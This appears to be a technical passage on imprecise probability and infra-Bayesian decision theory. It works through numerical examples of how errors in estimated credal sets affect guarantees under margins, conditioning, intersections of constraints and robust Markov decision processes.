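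A bound on the density near the threshold also gives a rate. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* notes that a small KR distance from a normal or exponential distribution implies a small error in all threshold probabilities. Zhou, Sakhanenko and Guo (2020), in *Prokhorov distance with rates of convergence under sublinear expectations*, start from a similar bound for the Prokhorov distance. This distance is the smallest ε such that, for every event, the probability under one distribution is at most ε more than the other distribution's probability of landing within ε of that event. If the true density of x is at most C, the error in the probability of x ≤ a is at most C + 1 times this distance. Zhou and colleagues derive a one-sided version of the bound for upper probabilities when suitably scaled sums of uncertain steps approach a single random process.

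### Adding a safety margin

An agent can avoid the jump by giving full credit only to outcomes that are safe by a margin w. It replaces the threshold utility with

g(x) = min { 1, (distance from x to the unsafe region) / w }.

For the machine, g is 0 when x is 0 or less, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at x = w. It is never above the threshold utility, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/w. If the directed KR distance from the true set K to the estimate K' is at most δ, the Lipschitz bound gives

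true probability of safety ≥ E_K(g) ≥ E_K'(g) − δ/w.

In the example with the point mass at 1/n, E_K'(g) and δ/w both equal 1/(nw) once n is at least 1/w. The agent can therefore count on 0, which is the true guarantee. For infradistributions, the same argument works with max{1, 1/w} times the infra-KR distance in place of δ/w.

With the margin, the agent gets only partial credit for outcomes that are safe by less than w. A narrower margin reduces the lost credit but increases δ/w. If every distribution in K' has a density of at most C between 0 and w, the lost credit is at most Cw/2, so the agent gives up at most Cw/2 + δ/w compared with the unadjusted guarantee. This bound is smallest at w = √(2δ/C), where it equals √(2Cδ).

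For example, suppose C is 0.1 per degree and δ is 0.05 degrees. The best margin is then 1 degree, and the agent subtracts at most 0.1 from its computed probability of safety. Halving or doubling the margin raises this bound to 0.125. To halve the total loss, the agent needs an estimate four times as accurate.

If the true set is a KR ball around observed data, a well-chosen margin loses nothing. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, describe the worst distribution in such a ball when the safe region is open. With N data points and a radius of θ, it is formed by moving points into the unsafe region, nearest first, over a total distance of at most θN. The last point may have only part of its probability mass moved.

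Suppose that ten measurements of x are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and seven values of at least 2 degrees, and that θ is 0.2. Nature can then move the ten points by a total of 2 degrees. Moving the two closest points to the threshold uses 1.5 degrees, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move a third of the next point's probability. The worst probability of overheating is 2.33/10, so the guarantee is 0.767. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the average value of g over the data is 0.9, and subtracting 0.2/1.5 also gives 0.767. With a margin of 1 or 2 degrees, the same calculation gives only 0.75.

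In general, the margin is exact if w equals the distance between the unsafe region and the first point that nature can't move completely. If nature can move every point completely, the guarantee is 0 anyway.

Noise in the outcome can also remove the jump. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* notes that after adding sufficiently smooth noise to two distributions, the KR distance between the originals bounds the total variation distance between the results. Uniform noise over a range of w degrees also works. Two uniform distributions over ranges of this width, with starting points s degrees apart, have a total variation distance of at most s/w, so the guarantee for any threshold is off by at most H_KR/w. This only helps if the noise affects the machine itself, because if it were added only to the agent's model, the agent would be answering a different question.

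Tian and Royset (2025), in *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations*, smooth thresholds in the opposite direction. They study problems that allow a decision only if it is safe with some required probability. A slightly low estimate can rule out a decision that is in fact allowed, as in the earlier example with a required success probability of 0.6. A margin would make this worse, and they warn that robust methods in general can be too pessimistic when constraints are tight.

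Instead, Tian and Royset approximate the constraint by a more lenient one and let the solver violate it for a penalty. The penalty has to become steeper as the estimate improves, but slowly enough that the total penalty for covering the estimation error still goes to zero. Under their conditions, the solutions approach those of the true problem. This suits a planner who wants nearly the right decision in the long run, but not an agent that needs a valid floor now, because a lenient approximation may overstate the probability of safety.

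### Why total variation is hard to learn

Closeness in total variation would make margins unnecessary, but an agent often can't get it from data. Suppose the agent observes n independent outcomes from a continuous distribution and estimates it by the empirical distribution, which gives each observation probability 1/n. The event "the outcome is one of the observed values" has probability 1 under the estimate and 0 under the true distribution, so the total variation distance between them is 1 for every n.

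Other estimators don't solve the problem in general. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) cites a theorem by Devroye and Györfi that, for any way of estimating probabilities from data, there is a distribution for which the error on some event exceeds 1/4 at every sample size. An agent can learn a distribution in total variation only if it can rule out enough distributions in advance, for instance by assuming that the distribution has a smooth density.

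For any event fixed in advance, the observed frequency converges to the true probability. Convergence in total variation requires this for all events at once, which *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (2014) describes as uniform setwise convergence. The difference matters to an agent that chooses its policy after seeing the data. Suppose a policy names n numbers and pays 1 if the next outcome is one of them. The agent will name the n numbers it has seen and compute a guarantee of 1, but the policy's true value is 0.

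An agent that observes x exactly can learn the probabilities of thresholds on a line without a margin, because the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem implies that the largest error in the probability of x ≤ a, over all a, goes to zero as the data grow. *Glivenko-Cantelli for f-divergence* (2025) extends this to a family of divergences that includes KL divergence, and notes that convergence can fail over all events, rather than just one-sided thresholds. The point masses at 1/n could not come from exact observations of an outcome that is always 0, but they could come from a sensor that reads slightly too high.

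The empirical distribution does converge in total variation when there are finitely or countably many outcomes. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend 2012) bounds the probability of a large error in both cases.

For continuous distributions on a bounded region, the KR distance between the empirical and the true distribution goes to zero as the sample grows, but slowly when each outcome consists of many numbers. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) gives a rate of n^(−1/d) for n samples from a d-dimensional distribution in high dimensions, and Fournier's *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) gives explicit constants. With d = 4, halving the KR distance takes about 16 times as much data. Halving the loss from the best margin takes about 256 times as much, because that loss shrinks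 like the square root of the KR distance.

The choice of distance also determines whether a ball around the data can contain the true distribution. If the true distribution is continuous, a total variation ball around the empirical distribution must have radius 1 to contain it, and a ball that large contains every distribution. Chen and colleagues point out that a KL ball contains only distributions that give probability 0 to everything the agent hasn't observed. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a radius at which a KR ball contains the true distribution with any required probability below 1. The worst-case probability of being unsafe over that ball is then an upper bound on the true probability, with the same confidence.

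KR balls have another advantage if the true credal set is itself a ball of known radius r around an unknown distribution. Suppose the agent uses a ball of the same radius around its estimate, which is at KR distance δ from the true centre. As in the earlier comparison of two balls, mixing any member of the estimated ball with the true centre, with weight δ/(r + δ) on the centre, brings it into the true ball. This changes the probability of any event by at most δ/(r + δ). The same argument works in the other direction, so the two balls converge in total variation as δ goes to zero, even if their centres stay at total variation distance 1.

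With r = 0.5 degrees and δ = 0.05 degrees, the guarantee for any utility between 0 and 1 is off by at most 0.09, whether or not the utility has jumps. If the true set is smaller than a ball of radius r, the agent can still use such a ball, but the resulting guarantee may be much lower than necessary.

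## Does closeness survive updating and the combining of constraints?

An agent usually updates its estimated credal set on observations and combines it with other sets that represent rival hypotheses or further constraints. Some of these steps keep a good estimate accurate, but others can turn a tiny error into the largest possible one.

### Mixtures, unions and Lipschitz maps

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, with credal sets K and J. If it gives K a probability of p, nature picks a member of each set and the agent faces their mixture with weights p and 1 − p. The lower expectation of f over all such mixtures is

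p · E_K(f) + (1 − p) · E_J(f),

so the error in a guarantee is at most the weighted average of the errors under K and J. If the agent has no grounds for any particular p, it can use the convex hull of the union of K and J. The lower expectation is then the smaller of E_K(f) and E_J(f), and its error is at most the larger of the two errors. These bounds hold for every f, so they carry over to the Hausdorff distances built on total variation and KR distance, and to the infra-KR metric.

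For example, let K be the range of success probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and let J be the range from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent estimates K as 0.65 to 0.85 and J as 0.29 to 0.5, so the distances between the true and estimated ranges are 0.05 for K and 0.01 for J. With equal weights, the true mixture runs from 0.45 to 0.65 and the estimated one from 0.47 to 0.675, so they are 0.025 apart. The hull of the union runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and its estimate from 0.29 to 0.85, so they are 0.05 apart.

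Aryal and colleagues call the two operations classical and Knightian mixtures, and their agent builds its beliefs by nesting them. The result is always at least as accurate as the least accurate set that went into it, however deep the nesting. Computer scientists use the same operations to model programs that make some choices at random and leave others unspecified. *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability* (Mio, 2020) uses the Hausdorff distance built on KR distance to compare the possible results of such programs. *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020) uses a theory of both operations under this distance to derive a bound on the distance between two compound expressions from the distances between their parts.

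An agent can also pass its set through a map g, for instance to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The guarantee of f after the map equals the guarantee of f(g(x)) before it. If g has a Lipschitz constant of c, then f(g(x)) changes at most c times as fast as f, so the KR distance grows by a factor of at most c. For the temperature conversion, c is 1.8. Total variation never grows under a map, because every event after the map corresponds to an event before it. A map with a jump can separate sets that are close in KR distance, just as a utility with a jump can.

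### Conditioning on a rare event

The distributions P = (e, 0, 1 − e) and Q = (0, e, 1 − e) over three outcomes have total variation distance e. If the agent learns that the third outcome has not occurred, P becomes (1, 0, 0), Q becomes (0, 1, 0), and the distance between them becomes 1, however small e is.

The rarity of the observation causes the trouble. Let B be the observed event, A an event inside B, and δ the total variation distance between P and Q. Then

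P(A|B) − Q(A|B) = [P(A) − Q(A)] / P(B) + Q(A|B) · [Q(B) − P(B)] / P(B).

Each difference in square brackets is at most δ in size, and Q(A|B) is at most 1, so the distance after conditioning is at most 2δ/P(B).

The factor of 2 turns out to be unnecessary, because the two terms partly cancel. Let q be Q(A|B) and let C be the part of B outside A. The right-hand side times P(B) equals

(1 − q) · [P(A) − Q(A)] + q · [Q(C) − P(C)],

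which is a weighted average of two numbers of size at most δ. The distance is therefore at most δ/P(B), and the example attains this bound, since e/e = 1.

For credal sets, we pair each member of one set with its nearest member of the other. If every member of the true set gives B a probability of at least β, and the distance H between the sets is less than β, then the sets are at most H/β apart after conditioning on B. An observation with a lower probability of 0.1 can increase a distance from 0.01 to 0.1. Long histories are harder, because any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. An initial distance of 0.01 then puts no useful limit on the distance after conditioning.

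Relative accuracy survives updating better. If P and Q give every event probabilities that differ by at most a factor of c, their conditional probabilities differ by at most a factor of c², however rare the observation is. No finite c works for the two distributions in the example, because Q gives probability 0 to an outcome that is possible under P. An agent that expects to condition on rare events therefore needs small percentage errors in small probabilities.

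Updating is also less risky when the evidence only reweights outcomes and never rules any out. Caprio and colleagues show that such an update is continuous in Hausdorff distance if the likelihood is positive and the outcome space is compact. A continuous positive likelihood has a positive minimum on a compact space, which keeps the probability of the evidence away from 0. Caprio and colleagues add that no single update rule is the right one for credal sets, so one has to check continuity for each rule separately.

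### A continuous updating rule

If the lower probability of B is 0, the bound H/β is useless, and some members of the set may have no conditional distribution given B. The theory of imprecise probability has two standard rules for this case. Under *natural extension*, the agent considers every distribution on B possible. Under *regular extension*, the agent drops the members that give B probability 0 and conditions the rest. When the lower probability is positive, both rules condition every member.

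*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* favours regular extension because natural extension can be far too cautious. In Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, a popular way to learn how often each category occurs, natural extension would leave the agent with no conclusions.

*A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2014) proves that both rules are continuous as long as the lower probability of the observation is positive, but that neither is continuous on the larger class of sets for which only the upper probability has to be positive. The distance used is, up to a factor of 2, the Hausdorff distance built on total variation.

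His simplest example has a payoff X of 1, 2 or 3, and the agent knows only that the expected payoff is at least x. It then learns that X is not 2. If x is 2, regular extension gives X a lower expectation of 2, because each member of the set gives 3 at least as much probability as 1. If x is 1.999, the set also contains a distribution that gives 1 a probability of 0.001 and 2 the rest. Conditioning this distribution leaves only the payoff 1, so the lower expectation drops to 1, even though the two sets were at most 0.001 apart before updating. An agent offered a sure payoff of 1.5 instead of X would turn it down if x were 2 and take it if x were 1.999. Natural extension also jumps at 2, where its lower expectation is 1, while for any x above 2 it is x.

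Cattaneo's other example is closer to ordinary statistics. An agent receives reports of nine trials, seven of them successes, and wants the lower probability of success in a tenth. Its credal set comes from a standard family of priors over the success rate, including priors under which success almost certainly never happens. If reports are always correct, seven successes rule out a success rate of 0, and regular extension gives a lower probability of 0.7. If each report has a tiny chance of being wrong, then under a prior that favours a success rate of 0 strongly enough, the most likely explanation is that all seven reports of success were wrong, so the lower probability is 0. Natural extension gives 0 in both cases, so it is continuous here, but only because the agent learns nothing from the reports.

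The members that cause these jumps gave the observation B almost no probability, so B is strong evidence against them. Cattaneo proposes discarding them with the *α-cut rule*, which conditions only the members that give B at least α times its upper probability, for some α between 0 and 1. He proves that the rule is continuous whenever the upper probability of B is positive.

In the payoff example, with α = 0.1, the lower expectation is 2 for x = 2 and 1.99 for x = 1.999. Below x = 2, the lower expectation falls 1/α times as fast as x until it reaches 1. In the trials example, with α = 0.01, the lower probability of success is about 0.701 if reports are always correct, 0.704 if one report in a hundred is wrong, and 0.727 if one in ten is. The constants in his proof also imply that if some member of each set gives the observation probability 1 and α is 0.1, the update multiplies the total variation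 distance by at most about 22.

Regular extension is the limit of the α-cut rule as α goes to 0, so a small α brings back a steep response. Under the α-cut rule, conditional and unconditional judgements may also no longer be coherent in Walley's sense. The order of the data can matter, because a member that the agent discards after one observation can't return, even if it predicts the next one well. Cattaneo notes that the agent can avoid this by storing how well each member has predicted the data so far. A worst-case reasoner also loses its guarantee if the cut removes the true distribution. This is rare for any single observation, because it happens only when the true distribution gives that observation a probability below α.

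In return, the agent can start from complete ignorance and still draw conclusions from data, which it can't do with either of the standard rules.

### The infra-Bayesian update and its normaliser

Conditioning every member can also make the agent abandon a good plan, as in the example of the lamp. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by taking account of what the plan earns if the observation turns out differently. Let L be 1 on the observed event and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the agent's utility outside the event. If f is its utility inside the event, the utility of the whole plan is

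f ★ g = L · f + (1 − L) · g.

Appel and Kosoy define the updated value of f as

h(f | L, g) = [h(f ★ g) − h(0 ★ g)] / N, with N = h(1 ★ g) − h(0 ★ g).

The subtraction and the *normaliser* N ensure that the constants 0 and 1 keep the values 0 and 1. N is the guarantee of a plan that earns 1 after the observation minus the guarantee of a plan that earns 0, so it measures how much is still at stake. For the lamp, h(1 ★ g) is 1/2 and h(0 ★ g) is 0, so N is 1/2 and the update had to double both a-measures after green. To update its a-measures, the agent restricts each measure to the event, adds the value of the rest to b and then rescales. Aryal and colleagues point out that the restriction maps straight lines to straight lines, so their agent only has to update the corners of its set.

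Now let h' be an estimate of h, and suppose that it misstates the guarantee of every whole plan by at most ε. Write Δ(f) for h'(f ★ g) − h(f ★ g), and write v and v' for the updated values of f under h and h'. Rearranging the definitions gives

N · (v' − v) = Δ(f) − (1 − v') · Δ(0) − v' · Δ(1).

For a utility between 0 and 1, v' also lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most 2ε in size, so

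|v' − v| ≤ 2ε / N.

The updated value is stable as long as N stays well above ε, but the bound becomes useless as N approaches 0. No better rule of this form could prevent that. For a single distribution, the update is ordinary conditioning and N is the probability of the event, and P and Q above end up at distance 1 from each other.

For a credal set, N lies between the lower and upper probabilities of the event, whatever g is. If a distribution attains the worst case for 1 ★ g, its expected value for 0 ★ g is lower by exactly its own probability of the event, so N is at least that probability. Similarly, if a distribution attains the worst case for 0 ★ g, N is at most its probability of the event. N equals the lower probability if g is 0 everywhere and the upper probability if g is 1 everywhere. Appel and Kosoy find g = 1 the more sensible choice for an agent that doesn't care about the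 other branch, since the worst case then tends to depend on distributions that made the observation likely.

Cattaneo's payoff example shows the difference. Let the payoffs 1 and 3 have utilities 0 and 1, and let the agent again learn that X is not 2. Regular extension gives a guarantee of 0.5 for x = 2 and 0 for x = 1.999. With g = 1, the infra-Bayesian update has N = 1, and its guarantee falls only from 0.5 to 0.4995. With g = 0, N is 0 for both values of x, so the update is undefined.

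When an agent holds several hypotheses h_i with prior weights w_i, updating the mixture gives each hypothesis a new weight proportional to w_i · N_i, where N_i is its own normaliser. A hypothesis under which little is at stake has a small normaliser, which makes its update unstable, but it also loses most of its weight. For example, if two hypotheses have equal weights and normalisers of 0.5 and 0.001, the mixture's normaliser is 0.2505, and an error of ε in the mixture's guarantees changes the updated value by at most about 8ε. With only the second hypothesis, the bound would be 2,000ε.

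Under the infra-KR metric, ε depends on the Lipschitz constant of f ★ g. If f and g take values between 0 and 1, this constant is at most the larger of the Lipschitz constants of f and g, plus the Lipschitz constant of L. Appel and Kosoy require L to be continuous, and also let it take values between 0 and 1 to represent uncertain evidence. Updating on the start of a history of discrete actions and observations causes no difficulty, because its indicator function is continuous.

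Conditioning on an event such as x > 0 on a line, however, can move close distributions far apart. Suppose the truth puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1, and the estimate puts half on 1/n and half on 1. The two distributions are 1/(2n) apart in KR distance, and the event has probability at least 1/2 under both. Conditioning on it turns the truth into a point mass at 1 but leaves the estimate unchanged, so for large n the distance jumps to nearly 1/2.

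### The loss before and after the observation

For fixed L and g, the updated value of f is h(f ★ g) minus a constant, divided by N. Neither the subtraction nor the division changes which f is best, so an agent that maximises the updated value picks the same continuation as one that maximises the guarantee of the whole plan.

The earlier bound on the loss from acting on an estimate then applies to whole plans. If the agent uses h' instead of h, it loses at most 2ε in guaranteed utility, measured before the observation. Measured afterwards, this loss is divided by N, so it can reach 2ε/N.

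Suppose the truth is P with e = 0.001 and the agent's estimate is Q. If the third outcome doesn't occur, the agent can bet on the first or the second, and a correct bet pays 1. It bets on the second and gets nothing, while a bet on the first would have paid 1 for certain. Its expected loss is 1 after the observation but only 0.001 before it, because the chance to bet arises with probability 0.001.

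The 2ε limit covers the whole plan, so mistakes after different observations can't add up to more than that, provided the agent computes each update with the g that its own plan yields. Errors after rare observations matter little if the designer wants the agent to do well on average over everything that may happen. But guaranteeing the agent's behavior in a rare emergency requires an ε that is small compared with N.

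### Intersecting two constraints

Suppose two sources each restrict the true distribution to a credal set. An agent that trusts both can use the intersection, whose guarantee is at least as high as that of either set. Appel and Kosoy also combine infradistributions this way.

Let the outcomes be a, b and c. One laboratory reports that a and b are equally likely, which gives the set S of all distributions with p(a) = p(b). Another measures the ratio of p(a) to p(b) with a small error, which gives the set S_n of all distributions with p(a) = (1 + 1/n) · p(b). The total variation distance between S and S_n is 1/(4n + 2), or about 0.0025 for n = 100.

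A distribution in both sets must satisfy both equations, which is only possible if p(a) and p(b) are 0, so the intersection contains only the point mass on c. For a utility of 1 on c and 0 elsewhere, the agent computes a guarantee of 1. If the second report had been exact, the intersection would have been S itself, which contains the distribution that splits its probability evenly between a and b, so the true guarantee is 0. The two reports nearly agree about the ratio of p(a) to p(b), but the agent concludes from them that neither a nor b will happen, and a larger n doesn't prevent this.

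In the limit, an error of this kind always makes the agent overconfident. If K_n and J_n converge to compact sets K and J, every limit of distributions in K_n ∩ J_n belongs to both K and J. As the estimates improve, extra members therefore disappear from the computed intersection, but members of the true intersection can still be missing. The computed intersection can even be empty, as when one source puts the probability of success at exactly 0.6 and another at exactly 0.601.

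### The cost to infra-Bayesian logic

This discontinuity has delayed work on *infra-Bayesian logic*, Kosoy's proposed formal language for describing an agent's hypotheses about its environment. One purpose is to give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions, as the theoretical agent AIXI does. A statement in this logic stands for a closed, convex set of measures, each with total mass at most 1. The set also contains every measure smaller than one of its members. "Or" stands for the convex hull of the union, and "and" for the intersection. "There is an x" stands for a pushforward along the map that drops x.

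On compact outcome spaces, "or" and "there is" are continuous, but "and" is not. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and for i ≥ 2 take the statements "the outcome is 1/2 − 1/i" and "the outcome is 1/2 + 1/i". As i grows, both converge to the statement "the outcome is 1/2". But for every i their intersection contains only the zero measure, which represents a contradiction.

"For all" doesn't preserve closeness either. No y puts the point (x, y) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1/n) for all x between 0 and 1, but in the limit the line is flat, and y = 0 works for all x. The *pullback*, which turns a belief about a function's output into the weakest belief about its input that fits, also fails to preserve closeness. If the function is max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, an output of 1/n can only come from an input of 1/n, while an output of 0 can come from any input between −1 and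 0.

The full version of the logic allows statements about statements, so its operations have to be continuous maps between spaces of such sets. When the researchers allowed discontinuous maps, pulling a belief back through two functions in turn no longer always gave the same result as pulling it back through their composite. Restricting the discontinuous maps to those that err in only one direction, as intersection does, did not fix this.

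They also tried changing the sets. Under one modified definition, mass may move to a nearby outcome if enough of it is lost in the move. For example, a mass of 3/4 at the point 1/3 counts as smaller than a mass of 1 at 0. The sets for 1/2 − 1/i and 1/2 + 1/i then share a measure at 1/2 with nearly full mass, and intersection becomes continuous. But this version of the logic needed operations that never increase distances, and intersection can increase them. In one example, two sets each move by 1/2 and their intersection moves by at least 2/3. Allowing larger Lipschitz constants caused the earlier problem with composites to return.

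The researchers found no working interpretation of the full logic. They were left with a weaker version on finite sets, which still covers the example environments they wanted to describe.

The finite version works because its sets contain measures with less than full mass. In the two-laboratory example, the enlarged versions of S and S_n for n = 100 share a measure that gives 0.5 to a, about 0.4975 to b and nothing to c. For a loss of 1 on a and b, the worst case over the intersection is 0.9975, close to the true value of 1. With infinitely many outcomes, two sets can be close without sharing any outcome, and allowing measures with less than full mass doesn't help.

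### Leaving room for error

An intersection is stable if the two true sets overlap substantially. Let K and J be credal sets over finitely many outcomes, with estimates K' and J' that are each within δ of the corresponding true set in total variation. Suppose that K and J share a member P₀ that stays in J whenever up to r of its probability is moved between outcomes.

Any P in the true intersection can be moved a fraction 2δ/r of the way towards P₀ without leaving K, so K' has a member Q within δ of the moved point. The moved point is also at least 2δ inside J, and therefore at least δ inside J', so J' also contains Q. Q is thus in the estimated intersection and at most δ + 2δ/r from P. A similar argument gives the same bound in the other direction. With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the two intersections are at most 0.021 apart. The laboratories' sets don't meet the condition, because moving any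 probability from a to b takes a distribution out of S.

Cattaneo's rule also intersects two sets, the credal set and the set of distributions that give the observation enough probability. This intersection is stable for the same reason. The member of the credal set that gives the observation its upper probability lies well inside the second set.

A credal set described by bounds on several expectations is also an intersection, with one constraint for each bound. In *Robustness of Natural Extension*, Troffaes and Hable study how such sets respond to small changes in the bounds when there are finitely many outcomes. Their condition for a stable description is that some member gives every outcome a positive probability. S has such a member, and the single equation p(a) = p(b) describes it stably, but stating that equation twice, as in the example of the two laboratories, does not. They repair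 unstable descriptions by mixing the set with the set of all distributions, which always gives a stable result at any positive weight. They list conditional lower previsions as an open problem.

If the agent knows a bound δ on its errors, it can enlarge each estimated set before intersecting, by adding every distribution within δ of it. The enlarged sets contain the true ones, so their intersection contains the true intersection, and the agent never overstates its guarantee. As δ goes to 0, the intersection of the enlarged sets converges to the true intersection.

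How much this caution lowers the guarantee depends on the angle at which the constraints meet, which also matters in imprecise bandits. Suppose the laboratories measured different things and both reports are right, so that p(a) equals both p(b) and 1.01 p(b). Then p(a) and p(b) must be zero, and c really is certain. With δ = 0.0001, the enlarged sets share distributions that give a and b a total probability of up to 0.08, and the guarantee falls from 1 to 0.92. If the constraints differed by 10% instead, the guarantee would be about 0.99.

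## How do errors in the set grow over many steps?

An agent that makes many decisions in a row uses its estimated credal sets at every step, and each use can add to the error in its guarantee. The total error depends on how far ahead the agent looks and whether the effects of early errors fade.

In a *Markov decision process*, the usual model of repeated decisions, the agent observes the current state and takes an action. The state and action determine a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, covers the version with uncertain transition probabilities, where the agent maximises its worst-case total reward. Gelb (2025), in *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, describes an infra-Bayesian counterpart. Each state and action have a credal set of distributions over the next state, and nature picks a member of it at every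 step. (Regret bounds for such processes limit what the agent loses while it learns these sets.)

In Gelb's example, a conservation group looks after a tiger population, which cannot recover once it is extinct. If the group manages the population, the tigers die out with probability 0.06 each year. If the group does nothing, the probability is known only to be between 0.08 and 0.2, because it depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure.

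### The discounted error bound

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the discount factor, so a reward t steps from now counts g^t times as much as a reward now. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − g puts the total between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, let V(s) be its guarantee from state s, r(s) its reward there, and T(s) the credal set from which nature picks the distribution of the next state. Then

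V(s) = (1 − g) · r(s) + g · E_T(s)(V).

Suppose that the agent uses estimated sets T'(s), each within e of T(s) in total variation, and computes the guarantee V'. Let Δ be the largest difference between V and V' in any state. Replacing T(s) by T'(s) changes the lower expectation of V by at most e, because V lies between 0 and 1. Replacing V by V' then changes it by at most Δ. So Δ ≤ g · (e + Δ), which gives

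Δ ≤ g·e / (1 − g).

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the guarantee is off by at most 0.099. The factor 1/(1 − g), here 100, is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the reward also depends on the next state, as in Grand-Clément's set-up, the bound rises slightly to e/(1 − g), or 0.1. Errors in the rewards don't build up, so misstating every reward by at most 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to the error.

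For single distributions, reinforcement learning researchers know this bound as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it overestimates how errors compound, because it lets more probability go astray than there is. If two processes differ by at most e at each step, their distributions still overlap by at least (1 − e)^t after t steps. Using this overlap, they get a smaller bound, which after normalisation is

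g·e / (1 − g + g·e).

For the numbers above, the smaller bound is 0.090. With e = 0.02, it is 0.66, while the simulation lemma gives 1.98, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The smaller bound also holds for credal sets, because every distribution that nature can pick from T(s) is within e of one in T'(s), and vice versa.

A variant of the tiger example shows that no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the reward is 1 in each year with tigers and 0 otherwise, and management makes extinction impossible. The true guarantee is then 1. If the agent's estimate allows an extinction probability of 0.001 a year, the agent computes a guarantee of 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.910, so the error is 0.090, equal to the bound. Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight with an equivalent two-state process.

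The same one-step error can matter far less. If the group does nothing, the worst extinction probability is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.0481. An estimate of 0.201 lowers the guarantee by only 0.0002, because the tigers probably die out within a few years and the error has little time to build up.

As in a single decision, an agent that picks its policy with the estimated sets loses at most twice the error in the guarantee, here 0.18. If only the directed distance from each T(s) to T'(s) is at most e, the agent still overstates its guarantee by at most the bound. Gelb describes a way to make this distance zero when a Markov decision process is too large for the agent to handle. The agent merges each group of states into one state, and gives the merged state a credal set that covers the transitions of all its members. The guarantee is then valid over any number of steps, although it may be low.

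### When nature's choices are linked

The formula for V(s) assumes that nature's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices at other steps. Researchers call uncertainty sets with no links between states *rectangular*. Nature's choice may still depend on the whole history, as in Gelb's version.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin twice and receives 1 if it lands heads and then tails. The probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If nature can change the coin between tosses, it picks 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, so the guarantee is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the same coin is used for both tosses, the guarantee is the smallest value of p(1 − p), which is 0.24. The one-step credal sets are the same in both cases, so e is 0, but the guarantees differ by 0.08. The error bound can therefore fail if nature's choices at different steps are linked in the true model but not in the estimated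 one.

An agent can deal with links between states by comparing whole models. If every true model has a counterpart in the estimated set that is within e of it in every state, and vice versa, Lobel and Parr's bound applies to each pair and therefore to the worst cases. But such guarantees are hard to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that without rectangularity, evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard even when there are finitely many states.

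The agent can also ignore the links and use the formula anyway. This gives nature extra options, so the guarantee stays valid but can be too low, such as 0.16 instead of 0.24. Caprio and colleagues describe the same relation in continuous time, where the distributions that nature can reach with one fixed model are among those it can reach by switching between models.

Links between actions in the same state are less of a problem. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and another does so with probability 1 − p. If nature can choose any p but must fix it before the agent acts, the agent can toss a fair coin to pick an action and reach the good state with probability 1/2. If nature can choose p after seeing the action, the guaranteed probability is 0. The step-by-step derivation still works when nature moves first, as long as e compares nature's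 choices for all actions together.

### A distance between whole histories

The agent can also compare the credal sets of whole histories. Infra-Bayesian work puts two histories that agree up to time T at distance g^T. Their normalised discounted utilities then differ by at most

(1 − g) · (g^T + g^(T+1) + …) = g^T,

so the utility has a Lipschitz constant of 1. By the Lipschitz bound for a single decision, the guarantee is off by at most the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of histories, built on KR distance.

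This distance is small if the one-step sets are close and nature's choices are free of links. One can pair the two processes so that they separate with probability at most e at each step. If they first separate at step t, the histories are g^t apart. The expected distance is therefore at most

g·e + g²·e(1 − e) + g³·e(1 − e)² + … = g·e / (1 − g + g·e),

which is the bound from before. In total variation, by contrast, the histories of a population that can't die out are at distance 1 from those of one with an extinction risk of 0.001 a year, because the second population eventually dies out with probability 1.

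The base of the metric has to suit the discount factor. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 but the metric puts histories that agree up to time T at distance 0.9^T. The utility can still change by 0.99^T, which is 1.1^T times the distance, so no Lipschitz constant works for all T. The utility is only Hölder continuous:

|u(h) − u(h')| ≤ d(h, h')^α, with α = ln 0.99 / ln 0.9 ≈ 0.095.

The average of d^α is at most the average of d, raised to the power α, so the same inequality holds for guarantees and KR distance. A KR distance of 0.001 then limits the change in the guarantee only to about 0.52.

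Errors as large as this bound suggests can actually occur. Histories at distance 0.001 agree for about 66 steps, but the agent gives more than half of its total weight to later steps. If one history has a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1 at every step from then on, their utilities differ by about 0.52. To keep the error below 0.01, the distance between the histories would have to be about 10^(−21).

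A base above the discount factor keeps the utility Lipschitz but increases the measured distance between the sets. With a base of 0.999, a one-step error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.50 instead of 0.090. An agent that becomes more patient should raise the base along with its discount factor.

### Changing the policy instead of the set

The metric on histories also shows what happens when the agent changes its policy. Take a hypothesis in the form of a set of environments, with finitely many actions and observations. For each policy, the hypothesis gives a credal set of histories, which is the closed convex hull of the distributions that the environments produce with that policy. Gelb proved in 2025 that if a sequence of deterministic policies converges, these credal sets converge in Hausdorff distance. (Policies converge to π if, for every T, they eventually make the same choices as π for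 the first T steps.)

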